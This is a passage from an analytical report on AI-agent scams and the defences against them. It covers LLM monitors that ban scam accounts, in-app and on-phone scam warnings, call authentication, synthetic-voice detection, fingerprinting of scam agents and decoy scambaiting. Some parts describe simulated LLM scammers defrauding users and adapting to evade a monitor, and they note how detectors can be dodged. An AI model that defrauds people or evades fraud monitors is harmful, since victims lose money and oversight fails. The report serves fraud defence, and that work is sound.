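| Defence | Users defrauded | Private conversations that ended in payment |
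|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on scam posts and in private chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| An LLM that monitors public activity and bans suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| All users encouraged to warn one another | 2% | 12.5% |

The benefit of the labels is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, what was apparently the same set of models defrauded between 11% and 18% of the users when there was no defence, so a fall from 15% to 10% could be mostly chance. The researchers also added the labels halfway through each run, which could not protect anyone who had already paid by then. They interpret the rise from 45.8% to 50.0% as a sign that the scammers adapted to the warnings, but with only ten scammers and 100 targets, this is weak evidence.

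Bans and shared warnings had much larger effects. Warnings worked nearly as well when only half the users took part. Real victims may speak up less than LLMs instructed to do so, since many people are ashamed of being cheated.

The monitor caught 74.5% of the scammers and banned no innocent users. In a further test, the researchers removed a fifth of the scammers in each of five rounds and showed the survivors what the banned accounts had posted, so that they could change their behaviour. The monitor's detection rate fell from about 90% to about 75%. This drop may not be due to adaptation, because the monitor caught about the same share in the main experiment, where no scammers had adapted.

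Three things limit what a real service can learn from the simulation. The monitor read public posts and comments, so it would have had much less to work with on a private messenger. Ren and colleagues also made the scammers exactly as active as ordinary users so that volume wouldn't identify them, and therefore never tested the timing and contact signals. Finally, none of the 100 innocent users was banned, but the true error rate could still be up to about 3%, which would mean 30 million people on a service with a billion users.

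### Warnings inside the app

WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, so it has put a detector on their phones. Meta (2026) described the feature, Scam Alert, in an August engineering post. When a user turns it on, the phone downloads a small model trained on scam conversations that other users have reported. The model checks messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts. If it detects a likely scam, the user gets a warning that the sender can't see.

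Starks (2026) reports in *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning* that the alerts became available to all users on 8 December 2026. The warning pauses the chat and shows where the sender is messaging from and any groups the two people share. The user can then block and report the sender or carry on. The alerts combine analysis of the text with account information, which is sensible because an agent can improve its text far more easily than it can acquire a shared history with the user.

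No message content leaves the phone unless the user chooses to share it. Meta receives only approximate totals of how many warnings appeared and what people did next, and says it needs the data on people's responses to measure false alarms. But a victim who already trusts the scammer will also mark the chat as safe, and Scam Alert will never flag that chat again. The totals would therefore not distinguish a successful scam from a false alarm. They also can't include scams that the model missed, and the engineering post gives no accuracy figures.

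Romance scams are particularly hard to detect. If the first messages look harmless and the victim saves the scammer as a contact, the model may have stopped checking by the time money comes up. People who turn on an optional scam detector are also probably already warier than average.

Messenger, Meta's other chat app, asks users whether they want to send recent messages for an AI review when a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, such as a suspicious job offer. This lets a more powerful model read the messages, with some loss of privacy, but only if the user has doubts.

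### Millions of removed accounts

Meta reports that in 2025 it took down 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts associated with criminal scam centres, about 30,000 a day. Joint operations with the police led to more removals in 2026. *Meta, Starlink and Microsoft team up with the FBI* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports more than 1.4 million deleted accounts and 63 arrests in June. In September, Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) described an operation against whole networks of scammers. In October, NigerianEye's *Meta removes 3.7m accounts in crackdown on West African scam networks* (2026) also gave a total of 3.7 million, for accounts, pages and groups removed in an operation involving 14 other technology companies. The two totals may overlap or match by coincidence, so adding them could count some removals twice.

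How much these removals hurt scammers depends on what the accounts were worth. Vendors charged an average of eight cents to get a fake account past Meta's text-message check. At that price, scammers could have replaced all 10.9 million accounts for less than $900,000. If each account had required a $70 identity, replacing them would have cost over $760 million. The total also includes accounts that Meta removed within an hour of registration, and counts them the same as accounts that scammers had used to court victims for a year.

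Meta also removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the advertisements Meta removed, so it doesn't measure what share of all scam advertisements Meta catches.

The removal totals, like the model providers' reports, leave out how long scam accounts survive and how many honest users lose access by mistake. They also don't show how many strangers each account contacts first, how much money victims lose after meeting a scammer on the service, or which accounts AI agents ran.

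Better cooperation between companies could help them detect scammers who move between apps. For example, a dating company that removes a fake profile could tell a messaging service which phone number the scammer had been giving out. Match Group, which owns Tinder, signed a voluntary industry agreement against scams in March 2026, along with Meta, OpenAI and others. The agreement commits them to work together but does not specify how often they will share such details.

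### Honest automation, labels and identity checks

Many of the signs that an AI agent is running an account will soon be common among ordinary customers. A personal agent may answer buyers at three in the morning or negotiate with ten sellers at once, and a shop's customer-service agent may talk to thousands of strangers. A marketplace that banned every account that behaved this way would lose honest users and still miss scammers who type their own messages.

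It is also hard to tell how much of an account's activity a person controls. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where agents offer people paid tasks. The busiest account using one kind of software connection posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under three display names, including "Claude". According to the study, rapid posting and repeated templates are evidence of automation, but people can use the same software connections themselves.

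One proposal is to label automated accounts. Scammers would leave the label off, but if honest businesses adopted it, a service could remove unlabelled automated accounts for breaking the labelling rule without having to prove fraud. The service would still have to recognise automation, which is hard when an agent paces its replies over many accounts. Labels may not protect people much either. Most people who took ViKing's fraudulent calls said they had recognised a machine, and many gave it the information anyway.

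Identity checks do more, because they make accounts expensive whether a person or an agent runs them. Meta already requires them of some advertisers and wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. Because the target is a share of revenue, many small advertisers could remain unverified. Criminals can also buy identities or use those of people they control. Checking everyone would exclude people without documents and create a store of sensitive data.

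A narrower rule would let unverified new accounts write to only a few strangers and require an identity check from anyone who wanted to contact more. The service wouldn't have to decide whether a person or an agent was writing. Suppose each unverified account can write to 20 strangers, and one stranger in 1,000 pays. To get 100 payments, an operator would need 5,000 accounts, which would cost $5,100 at the average price of passing WhatsApp's text-message check. A delivery-fee scam that collects $35 per payment would bring in only $3,500, so it would lose money. The expense would be small for a romance-investment gang that takes tens of thousands of dollars from each victim.

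## What telephone networks and handsets can detect

A scammer who phones victims needs a telephone number but not an account on a messaging service. The phone company can see whom that number calls, when and for how long, but it doesn't normally listen to the calls. The recipient's handset can analyse what is said if its owner allows it.

### How phone companies authenticate a number

A phone displays the number supplied by the caller's side. The two main systems for setting up calls have no built-in way to check that number because phone companies once assumed they could trust one another (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, *Robocalls*, 2026). Callers can therefore *spoof* a number, or display one they have no right to use.

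The U.S. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has enforced a partial remedy called STIR/SHAKEN since June 2021. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules, describes how it works:

1. The caller's phone company decides how much it knows about the customer and about the customer's right to use the number.
2. It writes the number, its own name and an attestation level (A, B or C) into a small record, signs the record digitally and attaches it to the call.
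3. Any companies that carry the call along the way pass the record on.
4. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with a public key. It can then use the attestation level to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

| Level | Has the company identified its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | A business calls from a number that the same company gave it |
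| B | Yes | No | A business calls through one company from a number it got from another |
| C | No | No | The call arrives from abroad |

Level A means that the caller has the right to use the number. A scammer who rents a number under a registered business name and uses an AI agent to make the calls still qualifies. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges that the system "does not let [the people who answer] know who is calling".

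### How many calls carry a signature

In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus had recorded (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its figures cover calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use it. Level A calls made up 33.8% of the total, up from 28.2% nine months earlier (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, 2025).

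The gaps in call signing are mostly in older and smaller networks. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls over internet technology, so a call that crosses an older line loses its signature. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*, which summarises data from the telecoms analytics company TNS, reports that 85% of calls between the largest U.S. phone companies carried a signature in 2025, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller ones.

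A call's level gives some indication of its risk. TransNexus classified 1.6% of level A calls as robocalls (automated calls, many of them lawful), compared with 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C. But level A calls are so numerous that they accounted for about 39% of the robocalls at these three levels. Blocking everything below level A would miss those robocalls and cut off many honest callers.

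Some of the level A ratings are also wrong, because phone companies grade their own customers. The FCC found that one company, Lingo Telecom, had given level A to 3,978 spoofed calls that played a fake recording of President Biden's voice. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had level A or B. The FCC blames dishonest phone companies, vague criteria and chains of resellers in which the company signing a call has never dealt with the person making it.

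Even when a call gets a signature it shouldn't have, the signature identifies the company that signed the call, so investigators know where to start tracing it. This works equally well whether a person or an AI agent was speaking.

### Patterns in who calls whom

Altwlkany and colleagues, who work for the communications company Infobip, set up more than 100,000 phone numbers to attract unwanted calls. Over 254 days the numbers received 8.7 million calls, 95% of them in the United States.

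The busiest 1% of caller IDs made 24.4% of the calls, and one made 416,015. Altwlkany and colleagues suggest that acting against high-volume callers could substantially reduce robocalls. However, the median caller ID made six calls to their numbers, and one operation can display many numbers in turn, so a limit on calls from each number would not stop much of the traffic.

The researchers found a better method, which was to link two caller IDs if both had called the same number within 24 hours. These links sorted the callers into separate clusters. To check whether the clusters were real campaigns, they scored how similar the callers' transcripts were in meaning, with 1 as identical. U.S. callers in the same cluster averaged 0.728, while those in different clusters averaged 0.516. The transcripts covered only 1,459 of the roughly 202,000 U.S. caller IDs in the analysis, but the difference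 was far too large to be chance.

This method would work on agents that never repeat their wording, since it needs only call times and phone numbers. It would miss an agent that calls each victim from only one number.

Call length is another signal. Most of the calls the researchers recorded lasted less than 20 seconds, and only about a quarter of those to U.S. numbers contained any speech. Some silent callers may have been checking which numbers were in use, and others may have had software that waits for a human voice before it plays a message. When the researchers started answering with a recorded warning, the number of calls sometimes fell to a tenth, which suggests many callers could tell nobody was there.

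Mobile networks can also look for *SIM boxes*, devices that hold many SIM cards and turn internet calls into local mobile calls. *SigN* (Kouam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier detectors that searched call records for SIM cards that made many calls, received none, hardly moved and sat close to others like them. The detectors averaged 94.5% accuracy in published tests, but this is less impressive than it sounds because SIM boxes are rare. If one SIM card in a thousand were in a SIM box, a program that labelled every card legitimate would be 99.9% accurate. Some SIM boxes can also imitate ordinary subscribers well enough to defeat these detectors.

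Kouam and colleagues therefore measured how long devices take to authenticate, which is harder to imitate. SIM box operators often keep the SIM cards in one place and the radio equipment in another, so every login to the network involves an exchange over the internet. In tests with 12 phones and seven SIM boxes on a 4G network, authentication took up to 23 times longer for SIM boxes with this split setup. This method would not detect a phone farm in which each phone contains its own SIM card. It would, however, flag people who use SIM boxes only to avoid international call charges, which is the main fraud the researchers had in mind.

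The table shows how these signals would probably change if an agent did the talking.

| Signal | Would an agent-run operation still produce it? |
|---|---|
| Many calls to strangers | Yes, unless the operator selects a few targets |
| Few answered calls | Yes, because people decide whether to answer before they hear a voice |
| Very short calls | Fewer, because an agent can hold a conversation where a recording can't |
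| Silent calls | Yes, if the operator still checks which numbers are in use |
| Frequent changes of number | Yes, because recipients block and report numbers whoever is speaking |
| Many SIM cards in one place | Yes, if the calls go through mobile networks |
| Many simultaneous calls from one customer | More than before, because each extra conversation needs no extra worker |

Most of these signals arise because scammers need to reach a lot of strangers. A school announcing a closure or a hospital confirming appointments may also make thousands of short calls in an hour, so phone companies need complaints or other evidence as well.

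### Recognising an artificial voice

Developers build a synthetic-speech detector by training a program on recordings labelled as human or artificial. The program learns small differences in sound between the two and gives each new recording a score. Its owner chooses the score above which it raises an alarm.

Phone lines remove some of the differences between real and fake voices. One set of test recordings imitates an ordinary line by keeping only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz and then compressing the sound. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) reports that compression raised the *equal error rate* of a simple detector that used 36 voice features from 9.5% to 23.5%. This is the error rate when the detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. For a version that used only the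 four features that held up best under compression, the rate rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. The increase was smaller mainly because this version started out worse, and the two were almost equally poor on compressed speech.

Compression can also make detectors mistake a real voice for an artificial one. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested newer methods that compress speech with neural networks. Some detectors had learned to treat traces of this compression as a sign of fakery, so they wrongly flagged genuine speakers more often when their voices had been compressed this way.

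The best results on realistic calls come from Microsoft. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, had 80 people in different countries phone a call centre and play honest customers or fraudsters. The fraudsters used ten speech generators between them, and either fed the artificial voice straight into the call or played it through a loudspeaker near the phone. The researchers did not use any of these calls for training.

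The best all-round detector, set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine voices, caught 88.2% of artificial voices fed into the call and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. A model about a ninetieth of the size caught 89.4% of the voices fed into the call but fewer of those played through a loudspeaker. Training on artificial speech that had already been through a phone call helped most, more than using a larger model. This is useful for phone companies, which would have to check a great many calls at low cost.

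These calls were still role-played, and speech generators have had more than a year to improve. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper from a company that sells a detector, describes a newer, independent benchmark with two telephone versions of its 4,524 clips, one for older lines and one for modern mobile calls. The benchmark's organisers had not yet published any telephone results by November 2026.

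A detector that catches three quarters of artificial voices would still do far better than people, judging by the 22 listeners who heard clips of scam calls in a study by Bhatti and colleagues.

### Slow answers and odd requests

A pause before answering may indicate a voice agent, but it was never strong evidence because people also answer late on a bad international line. It is becoming weaker evidence as agents get faster, and DirectDefense's agent was already quicker than ViKing.

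The person who answers can also test the caller. *PITCH* (2024) lists tasks that are easy for a human on the phone but might degrade an artificial voice, such as whispering, singing, speaking unusually high or low, and changing volume or speed. The tasks can come in random order so that the caller can't prepare. They were designed to detect software that changes a human caller's voice as they speak. Such software may never have learned how the imitated person sounds when whispering.

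A fully automated agent, however, generates its own speech, so it may be able to whisper on request or politely decline. Another test in *PITCH*, in which the listener suddenly tells the caller to stop talking, looks more useful against agents. The reaction time may expose a machine that, like ViKing, tends to talk over people. But agents that handle interruptions better are more pleasant to talk to, so companies that sell voice agents for legitimate uses have a strong reason to remove this clue.

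Tests like these suit a bank's call centre, where staff can use them routinely. Someone called at home would first have to be suspicious enough to ask a stranger to sing, and a genuine bank employee might also refuse.

### Warnings during the call

Google's Scam Detection analyses what a caller says, so it doesn't need to determine whether the voice is real. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that a model on the phone looks for conversation patterns typical of scams. If a caller asks for gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning. An AI agent that makes the same request should trigger the same warning as a human caller.

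The feature works on Pixel phones in 12 countries, but outside the United States it requires a Pixel 9 or later, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* adds the Samsung Galaxy S26 in the United States and says the feature already helps millions of users.

No one outside Google knows how well the feature works. The company cites its own research and a survey of early users as evidence that the alerts made people more cautious, and warns that the feature "is not 100% accurate". Google has not said what share of scam calls the feature catches or how often it interrupts an honest call. An outside comparison of smartphones, which Google paid for, ranked the Pixel 9 Pro first for built-in security and fraud protection, but the ranking doesn't provide either figure.

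A fair test of scam detection would include harmless calls that sound suspicious, because a real bank phoning about a stolen card uses much the same vocabulary as a thief pretending to be that bank. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025), a study of LLMs that read call transcripts during the call, used Chinese transcripts of real calls and added invented ones. The researchers planted suspicious keywords in the invented calls, both ordinary conversations and scams.

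Google has made several choices to protect privacy, and most of them also limit the protection:

- **The phone keeps no recording.** Neither the sound nor a transcript leaves the device, so Google can't review the calls it got wrong unless it finds another source of examples.
- **The feature is off until the owner turns it on.** Like WhatsApp's Scam Alert, it will therefore mostly protect people who are already wary.
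- **The phone beeps at the start of the call and again during it.** This is fair to honest callers, but it also tells a scammer that software is checking the conversation.
- **The feature ignores calls from saved contacts.** A victim who has saved the scammer's number gets no warning.

Other warnings don't need to analyse speech. Google (2025) introduced one on Android phones that appears when someone opens a participating banking app while on a call with an unknown number and sharing their screen. Strangers rarely have a legitimate reason to watch someone use a banking app, so this combination is much better evidence of fraud than a synthetic voice. Google first piloted the warning with the UK banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut.

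Another feature deals with scammers who clone a relative's voice and spoof the relative's number. Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit (2026) describe this check between two Android phones in *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*. When a saved contact calls, the contact's phone silently sends an encrypted confirmation. If none arrives, the recipient's phone queries the contact's phone and shows a warning if the reply is that no call is under way. The quality of the cloned voice makes no difference to this check. But both people need Google's phone app and compatible messaging software, and the check can't help with a stranger who calls from their own number.

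### When honest callers use artificial voices

An artificial voice is evidence of fraud only if scammers use one more often than honest callers do. Suppose a person gets 1,000 calls from strangers, 20 of them scams, and half of the scammers use artificial voices. The table shows what a perfect voice detector would achieve as honest businesses adopt voice agents.

| Share of honest calls with an artificial voice | Calls flagged | Scams among them | Chance that a flagged call is a scam |
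|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 20 | 10 | About 50% |
| 5% | 59 | 10 | 17% |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% |

In the last row, a flagged call is no more likely to be a scam than any other call. If honest businesses used artificial voices even more, a flagged call would be slightly less likely to be a scam than other calls. Even a perfect detector of artificial voices would also miss the ten scammers who use their own voices.

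A synthetic voice can still help reveal a scam when the caller claims to be a particular person. If a man phones his bank, or a granddaughter phones for bail money, the voice should be human. Microsoft's researchers tested their detector for calls like the one to the bank. But customers who can't speak may use speech software, and others may soon have a personal agent call the bank for them. The bank would then need to verify that the customer had authorised the agent, which a voice detector can't do.

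### The rules on AI voices

In February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which requires callers to get the recipient's consent before using an artificial voice. The ruling covers voice cloning, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024). For automated sales calls, the consent must be in writing, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *TCPA unsolicited robocall ban now includes AI generated voices* (2024) explains.

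An agent that phones strangers to defraud them will rarely have their permission to call. The authorities can therefore act against the agent's operator for making the calls, without proving that anyone lost money. But a phone company cannot tell from a call's signature or timing whether the recipient agreed to it.

Some calls are also exempt from the consent rule. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September, describes how banks may make automated calls to customers' mobiles about suspected fraud. A lawful call in an artificial voice may therefore open with the same story as a call from a scam agent posing as the bank. The order relaxed the condition that the customer must have given the bank the number. It also lets callers treat a request to stop as covering only one type of informational call, so someone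 can refuse payment reminders and still get fraud alerts. These changes took effect on 25 November 2026, according to *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026).

Callers do not yet have to disclose that a voice is artificial. In September 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new rules for them. CallSphere's *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules* (2026), a guide from a company that sells voice agents, describes the disclosure requirement as still unsettled. Such a requirement, like a label on automated accounts, would mainly help by making undisclosed AI suspicious.

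The Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked the FCC to let political callers call mobile phones with AI voices without consent, which would make unsolicited AI voices more common. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) quotes FCC commissioner Anna Gomez predicting "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The FCC had not decided by 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

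The FCC is focusing more on the companies that let illegal calls onto the network. Its May 2026 proposal would write the criteria for levels A, B and C into its rules and require phone companies to check more carefully whose calls they accept. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on 19 November to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to U.S. phone numbers. These measures apply whether a person or an AI is speaking.

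Chile also regulates the number a call comes from instead of the voice. Since August 2025, businesses there have had to use numbers starting with 809 for sales calls and numbers starting with 600 for calls that customers have requested. People can tell what kind of call it is before they answer, and they have reason to distrust a sales call from any other number.

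## Identifying an agent by talking to it

Anyone who talks to a scam agent can read what it writes, even if the operator runs an open-weight model and encryption hides the chat from the messaging service. Investigators can study that text for signs of which software produced it. They can also pose as victims and ask where to send the money.

### Naming the model and matching the agent

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) treats an agent as a combination of a model and a system prompt. *Attribution* means picking the model, or the prompt, from a list of known candidates. *Fingerprinting* means judging from text alone whether two conversations came from the same agent, even if nobody has studied that agent before. An investigator could use attribution to work out which provider to contact, and fingerprinting to connect last week's scam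 on one app with today's on another.

To collect conversations in which they knew the agent's identity, the researchers had a small Qwen model, which they call the detective, chat with agents built from six models and 40 system prompts. The detective talked about everyday matters such as refunds and book clubs, so that an operator reading along wouldn't notice a test. This produced 240,000 conversations.

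A simple program trained on features such as word choice, punctuation and sentence length identified the right model 98% of the time. It could usually tell apart two sizes of the same OpenAI open-weight model. Identifying the prompt was harder. The program chose correctly between two prompts 91% of the time on average, but with more candidates another program did no better than about 63%.

The 98% figure applies only when the agent runs on one of the six models. The method would also assign one of those six names to an agent running on any other model, or to a human scammer. The six models were also small or old by late 2026. White and colleagues couldn't test attribution on real scammers, because nobody knew which models those scammers used, if any.

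Attribution also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt. An operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes, so investigators could never keep the labelled conversations up to date.

### Linking two conversations

Fingerprinting avoids this problem because it requires no examples from the agent in question. White and colleagues trained a language model to read two conversations together and score how likely they were to come from the same agent. They trained it on 15 prompts and tested it on five new ones. When the two conversations came from different agents, both agents ran on the same model, so only their instructions differed.

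The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1. The program reached 0.77 from a single pair of conversations and 0.94 when it combined 50 conversations per agent. The table shows what this means for an investigator willing to wrongly link one non-matching pair in 100 (a false-positive rate of 1%).

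| Conversations per agent | Matching pairs found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 50 | 90% |

Another table in the paper gives a worse result for 50 conversations, 76% with a false-positive rate of 7%, perhaps because the researchers combined the scores differently.

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, false links can outnumber true ones when there are many conversations to compare. Suppose 100 agents each produce ten conversations and victims report all 1,000. These form 499,500 pairs, of which 4,500 come from the same agent. Comparing single conversations would find about 1,030 of the true links and create about 4,950 false ones, so only about one link in six would be right. Combining conversations makes the comparison much more accurate, but the investigator must already know which ones belong together, for instance because they came from the same account. The method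 is therefore better suited to comparing two accounts with many conversations each than to sorting a large collection of victims' screenshots.

An agent is easiest to identify from the start of a conversation. In 24-turn conversations, the AUC was 0.88 for the first three turns and 0.77 for passages after the sixth turn. A victim who saves only the final demand for money would therefore give investigators weaker evidence than one who saves the first greeting.

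The program also worked fairly well when another model reworded every reply as a disguise. The AUC fell by 0.10, but ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94. White and colleagues infer that the program relies more on the content of messages than on their style.

### A test on suspected scammers

Prompts written for an experiment may be easier to tell apart than those in real use, so the researchers also tested the customer-service chatbots of five airlines. They removed the airlines' names and the first messages and changed the destinations, and the AUC was still between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on how many comparisons the program combined.

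They then used conversations between suspected scammers and decoy victims, which are people or programs that pose as targets to study or delay a scammer. In 471 pairs of conversations, the same account had contacted two decoys. They reshuffled these conversations into 471 pairs in which the two accounts were different.

The first AUC was 0.96, but many accounts had sent the same messages to both decoys, which made matching easy. After the researchers removed the repeated messages, the AUC fell to 0.87 according to the paper's list of contributions, or 0.81 according to its results section, so 0.81 is the safer figure.

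The test only matched contacts to one another, so it did not establish that any of the suspected scammers were machines. A worker pasting from a script would match just as an agent would. The researchers removed about four repeated messages per pair, which is consistent with what is known about compound workers using playbooks. They replaced personal names but apparently not the rest of each scammer's story, so the program may have recognised the same supposed job or home town in both chats. Such a match would help to trace a gang but would not be evidence that the scammer was an AI.

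A match doesn't prove that the same gang was behind both conversations either, because two gangs that bought the same software might share a prompt. One gang might also use several prompts, so a mismatch doesn't rule out a single gang. White and colleagues also warn that the method could identify a private person whose assistant has unusual instructions. They want investigators to use it only on public commercial services and in cases of suspected large-scale abuse.

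### What decoys collect

The decoy conversations came from Chatterbox, the system described in *Victim as a Service*. Its designers invented 37 people, gave them accounts on Bluesky and Truth Social, and waited for scammers to write first. A researcher decides whether each new contact looks like a scam before an LLM takes over the conversation. The LLM also needs approval to send a selfie or move to WhatsApp.

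In one 28-day conversation, a supposed Ukrainian beautician asked the decoy to switch apps on the fifth day. She then brought up Bitcoin, and on the twelfth day she pressed him to install a trading app from outside the official store.

The decoy uses its ignorance to collect payment and contact details. If the scammer proposes a way to pay, the decoy asks for the exact account, then claims that the payment isn't working and asks for another. Each excuse can expose another bank account, payment handle or cryptocurrency wallet. Similar excuses about messaging apps yield phone numbers and usernames. The decoy refuses to pay with gift cards because bank and cryptocurrency payments are easier to trace.

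Decoys look like fake accounts. Chatterbox's designers paid an outside service to get theirs past phone-number checks, as scammers do. If platforms became better at removing fake accounts, they would also remove decoys unless the researchers had told them which accounts were decoys.

Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, measured how often decoys succeed. Their data came from a company whose system wrote to 2,638 email addresses that scammers had used. ChatGPT drafted the messages, and a person checked each one before it was sent. Over five months, the system obtained mule account details from 466 of the addresses (17.7%). It got no reply from about half of the addresses, often because they were already dead.

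The paper reports a 32% success rate among scammers who answered, but it also reports that 1,285 answered, which would make the rate 36%. The 466 successful conversations may have yielded fewer than 466 different accounts, since a gang may give the same account to several people.

Half of the successful conversations reached that point within 3.3 days. They were with email scammers who wanted payment, and the decoys often simply asked where to send the money. A romance scammer who spends weeks building trust would take longer.

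Editing by the company's staff made little difference to the success rate. For 120 days they sent ChatGPT's drafts unchanged, and 17.8% of conversations succeeded. For another 34 days they could edit the drafts, and 17.3% succeeded. Siadati and colleagues report that disclosures came sooner with editing, after an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9. But a 34-day period can't include the slowest disclosures, one of which took more than 120 days, so the comparison exaggerates any benefit.

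The company passed the accounts to financial institutions, which can act on them whether a person or an agent disclosed them. The usefulness of a decoy that only wastes time depends much more on whether a person or an agent is calling. In November 2024, the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI "granny" that answers scam calls by itself. According to Virgin Media O2, it kept fraudsters talking for up to 40 minutes at a time. Virgin Media O2's *O2's AI granny Daisy unveils what she's learnt* later reported more than 1,000 calls and hundreds of hours, so the average call probably lasted at least about ten minutes.

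Those hours may have spared some real victims, but O2 does not estimate how many. Willison (2025), in *O2 unveils Daisy, the AI granny wasting scammers' time*, found it hard to tell whether Daisy was a lasting project or a marketing gimmick. A 40-minute call would achieve less against a voice agent, which could talk to other people at the same time. Most of the calls that Fang and colleagues tested in 2024 cost 6 to 15 cents a minute, so 40 minutes would have cost the operator between $2.40 and $6.

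### When scammers look for decoys

If decoys become common, scammers will try to spot them. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) model this as a game between an automated scammer and an automated decoy. The scammer starts out knowing only what share of targets are decoys, and each reply helps it judge whether this target is one. The decoy knows what stage the scam has reached and what the scammer just did, but not how suspicious the scammer is.

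Each reply looks normal, ambiguous or suspicious. In the basic version of the game, 5% of real victims' replies look suspicious, compared with 30% of decoys' replies. If 30% of targets are decoys, the scammer starts out 70% confident that a target is real. After one suspicious reply, Bayes' rule reduces this to

(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 28%.

The scammer then decides whether to continue, based on the following payoffs.

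| Event | Scammer's payoff | Decoy's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn with a decoy | −5 | +3 |
| Each turn with a real victim | 0 | None |
| A victim pays | +100 | None |
| The decoy obtains a payment account | 0 | +150 |
| The scammer gives up | −20 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, decoys obtain account details in 22.9% of their conversations. If scammers become as good at spotting decoys from their replies as the model allows, and the decoys don't improve, the success rate falls to 2.4%. Asking directly for account details more than doubles a decoy's success against a scammer who can't recognize decoys, but even a modest improvement in detection removes nearly all of that advantage.

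Decoys that imitate victims better can recover much of the loss. Satyam and colleagues conclude that the defender wins if both sides improve "at the same pace", but their figures don't support this, because the decoys are ahead at each of the three steps. On scales from 0 to 1, the decoys' mimicry rises to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, while the scammers' detection rises to 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50. It also isn't clear that equal scores on the two scales take equal effort.

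In the model, scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys make up 55% to 60% of targets. The fake dating apps had at least 25,000 users, so defenders would have needed more than 30,000 decoys to reach 55%. Decoys collect the most accounts when they make up about 45% of targets, because scammers give up too quickly above that share.

Most of the numbers in the model are assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge, and the penalty for wasted turns matters a great deal for AI agents. The scammer loses 5 points for each turn wasted on a decoy, a twentieth of the value of a payment. In Squire's marketplace simulation, a turn cost about half a cent and a payment was worth at least $35, so the true ratio would be closer to 1 in 7,000, too small for wasted turns to make scamming unprofitable.

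Decoys might collect more accounts, though. When Satyam and colleagues cut the cost of a turn to one-eighth, scammers stopped giving up on conversations and earned more, but decoys also obtained accounts in 32.1% of conversations, up from 21.8%. This is partly because the simulated scammer loses no points for revealing an account, so it doesn't try to protect it. A real operator who had paid for a mule account would be more careful.

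The researchers also simulated whole campaigns, in which scammers started with 50 mule accounts and defenders with 1,000 email identities. The scammers ran out first every time, but the simulation didn't let either side buy replacements. The effect on a real gang depends on how quickly banks close its accounts and how cheaply it can replace them.

### Simulated calls that reward delay

*Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) used a different game, in which the decoy tries to keep the scammer busy. The study simulated 300 phone calls in text, 100 each with GPT-4, Mixtral and a DeepSeek model, with each model playing both sides. The scammer wanted a full set of payment-card details, while the decoy tried to make the call last up to 50 turns by stalling and giving out invented details bit by bit. Both could choose among ten tactics and consult the results of the 20 most recent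 calls.

| Model | Average length | Calls won by the scammer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 42 turns | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 35 turns | 49% |
| Mixtral | 29 turns | 88% |

A scammer could win by hanging up early or by getting all the card details. The details were fake, so a win meant only that the decoy had stopped wasting the scammer's time. DeepSeek's decoy did best by answering questions with more questions.

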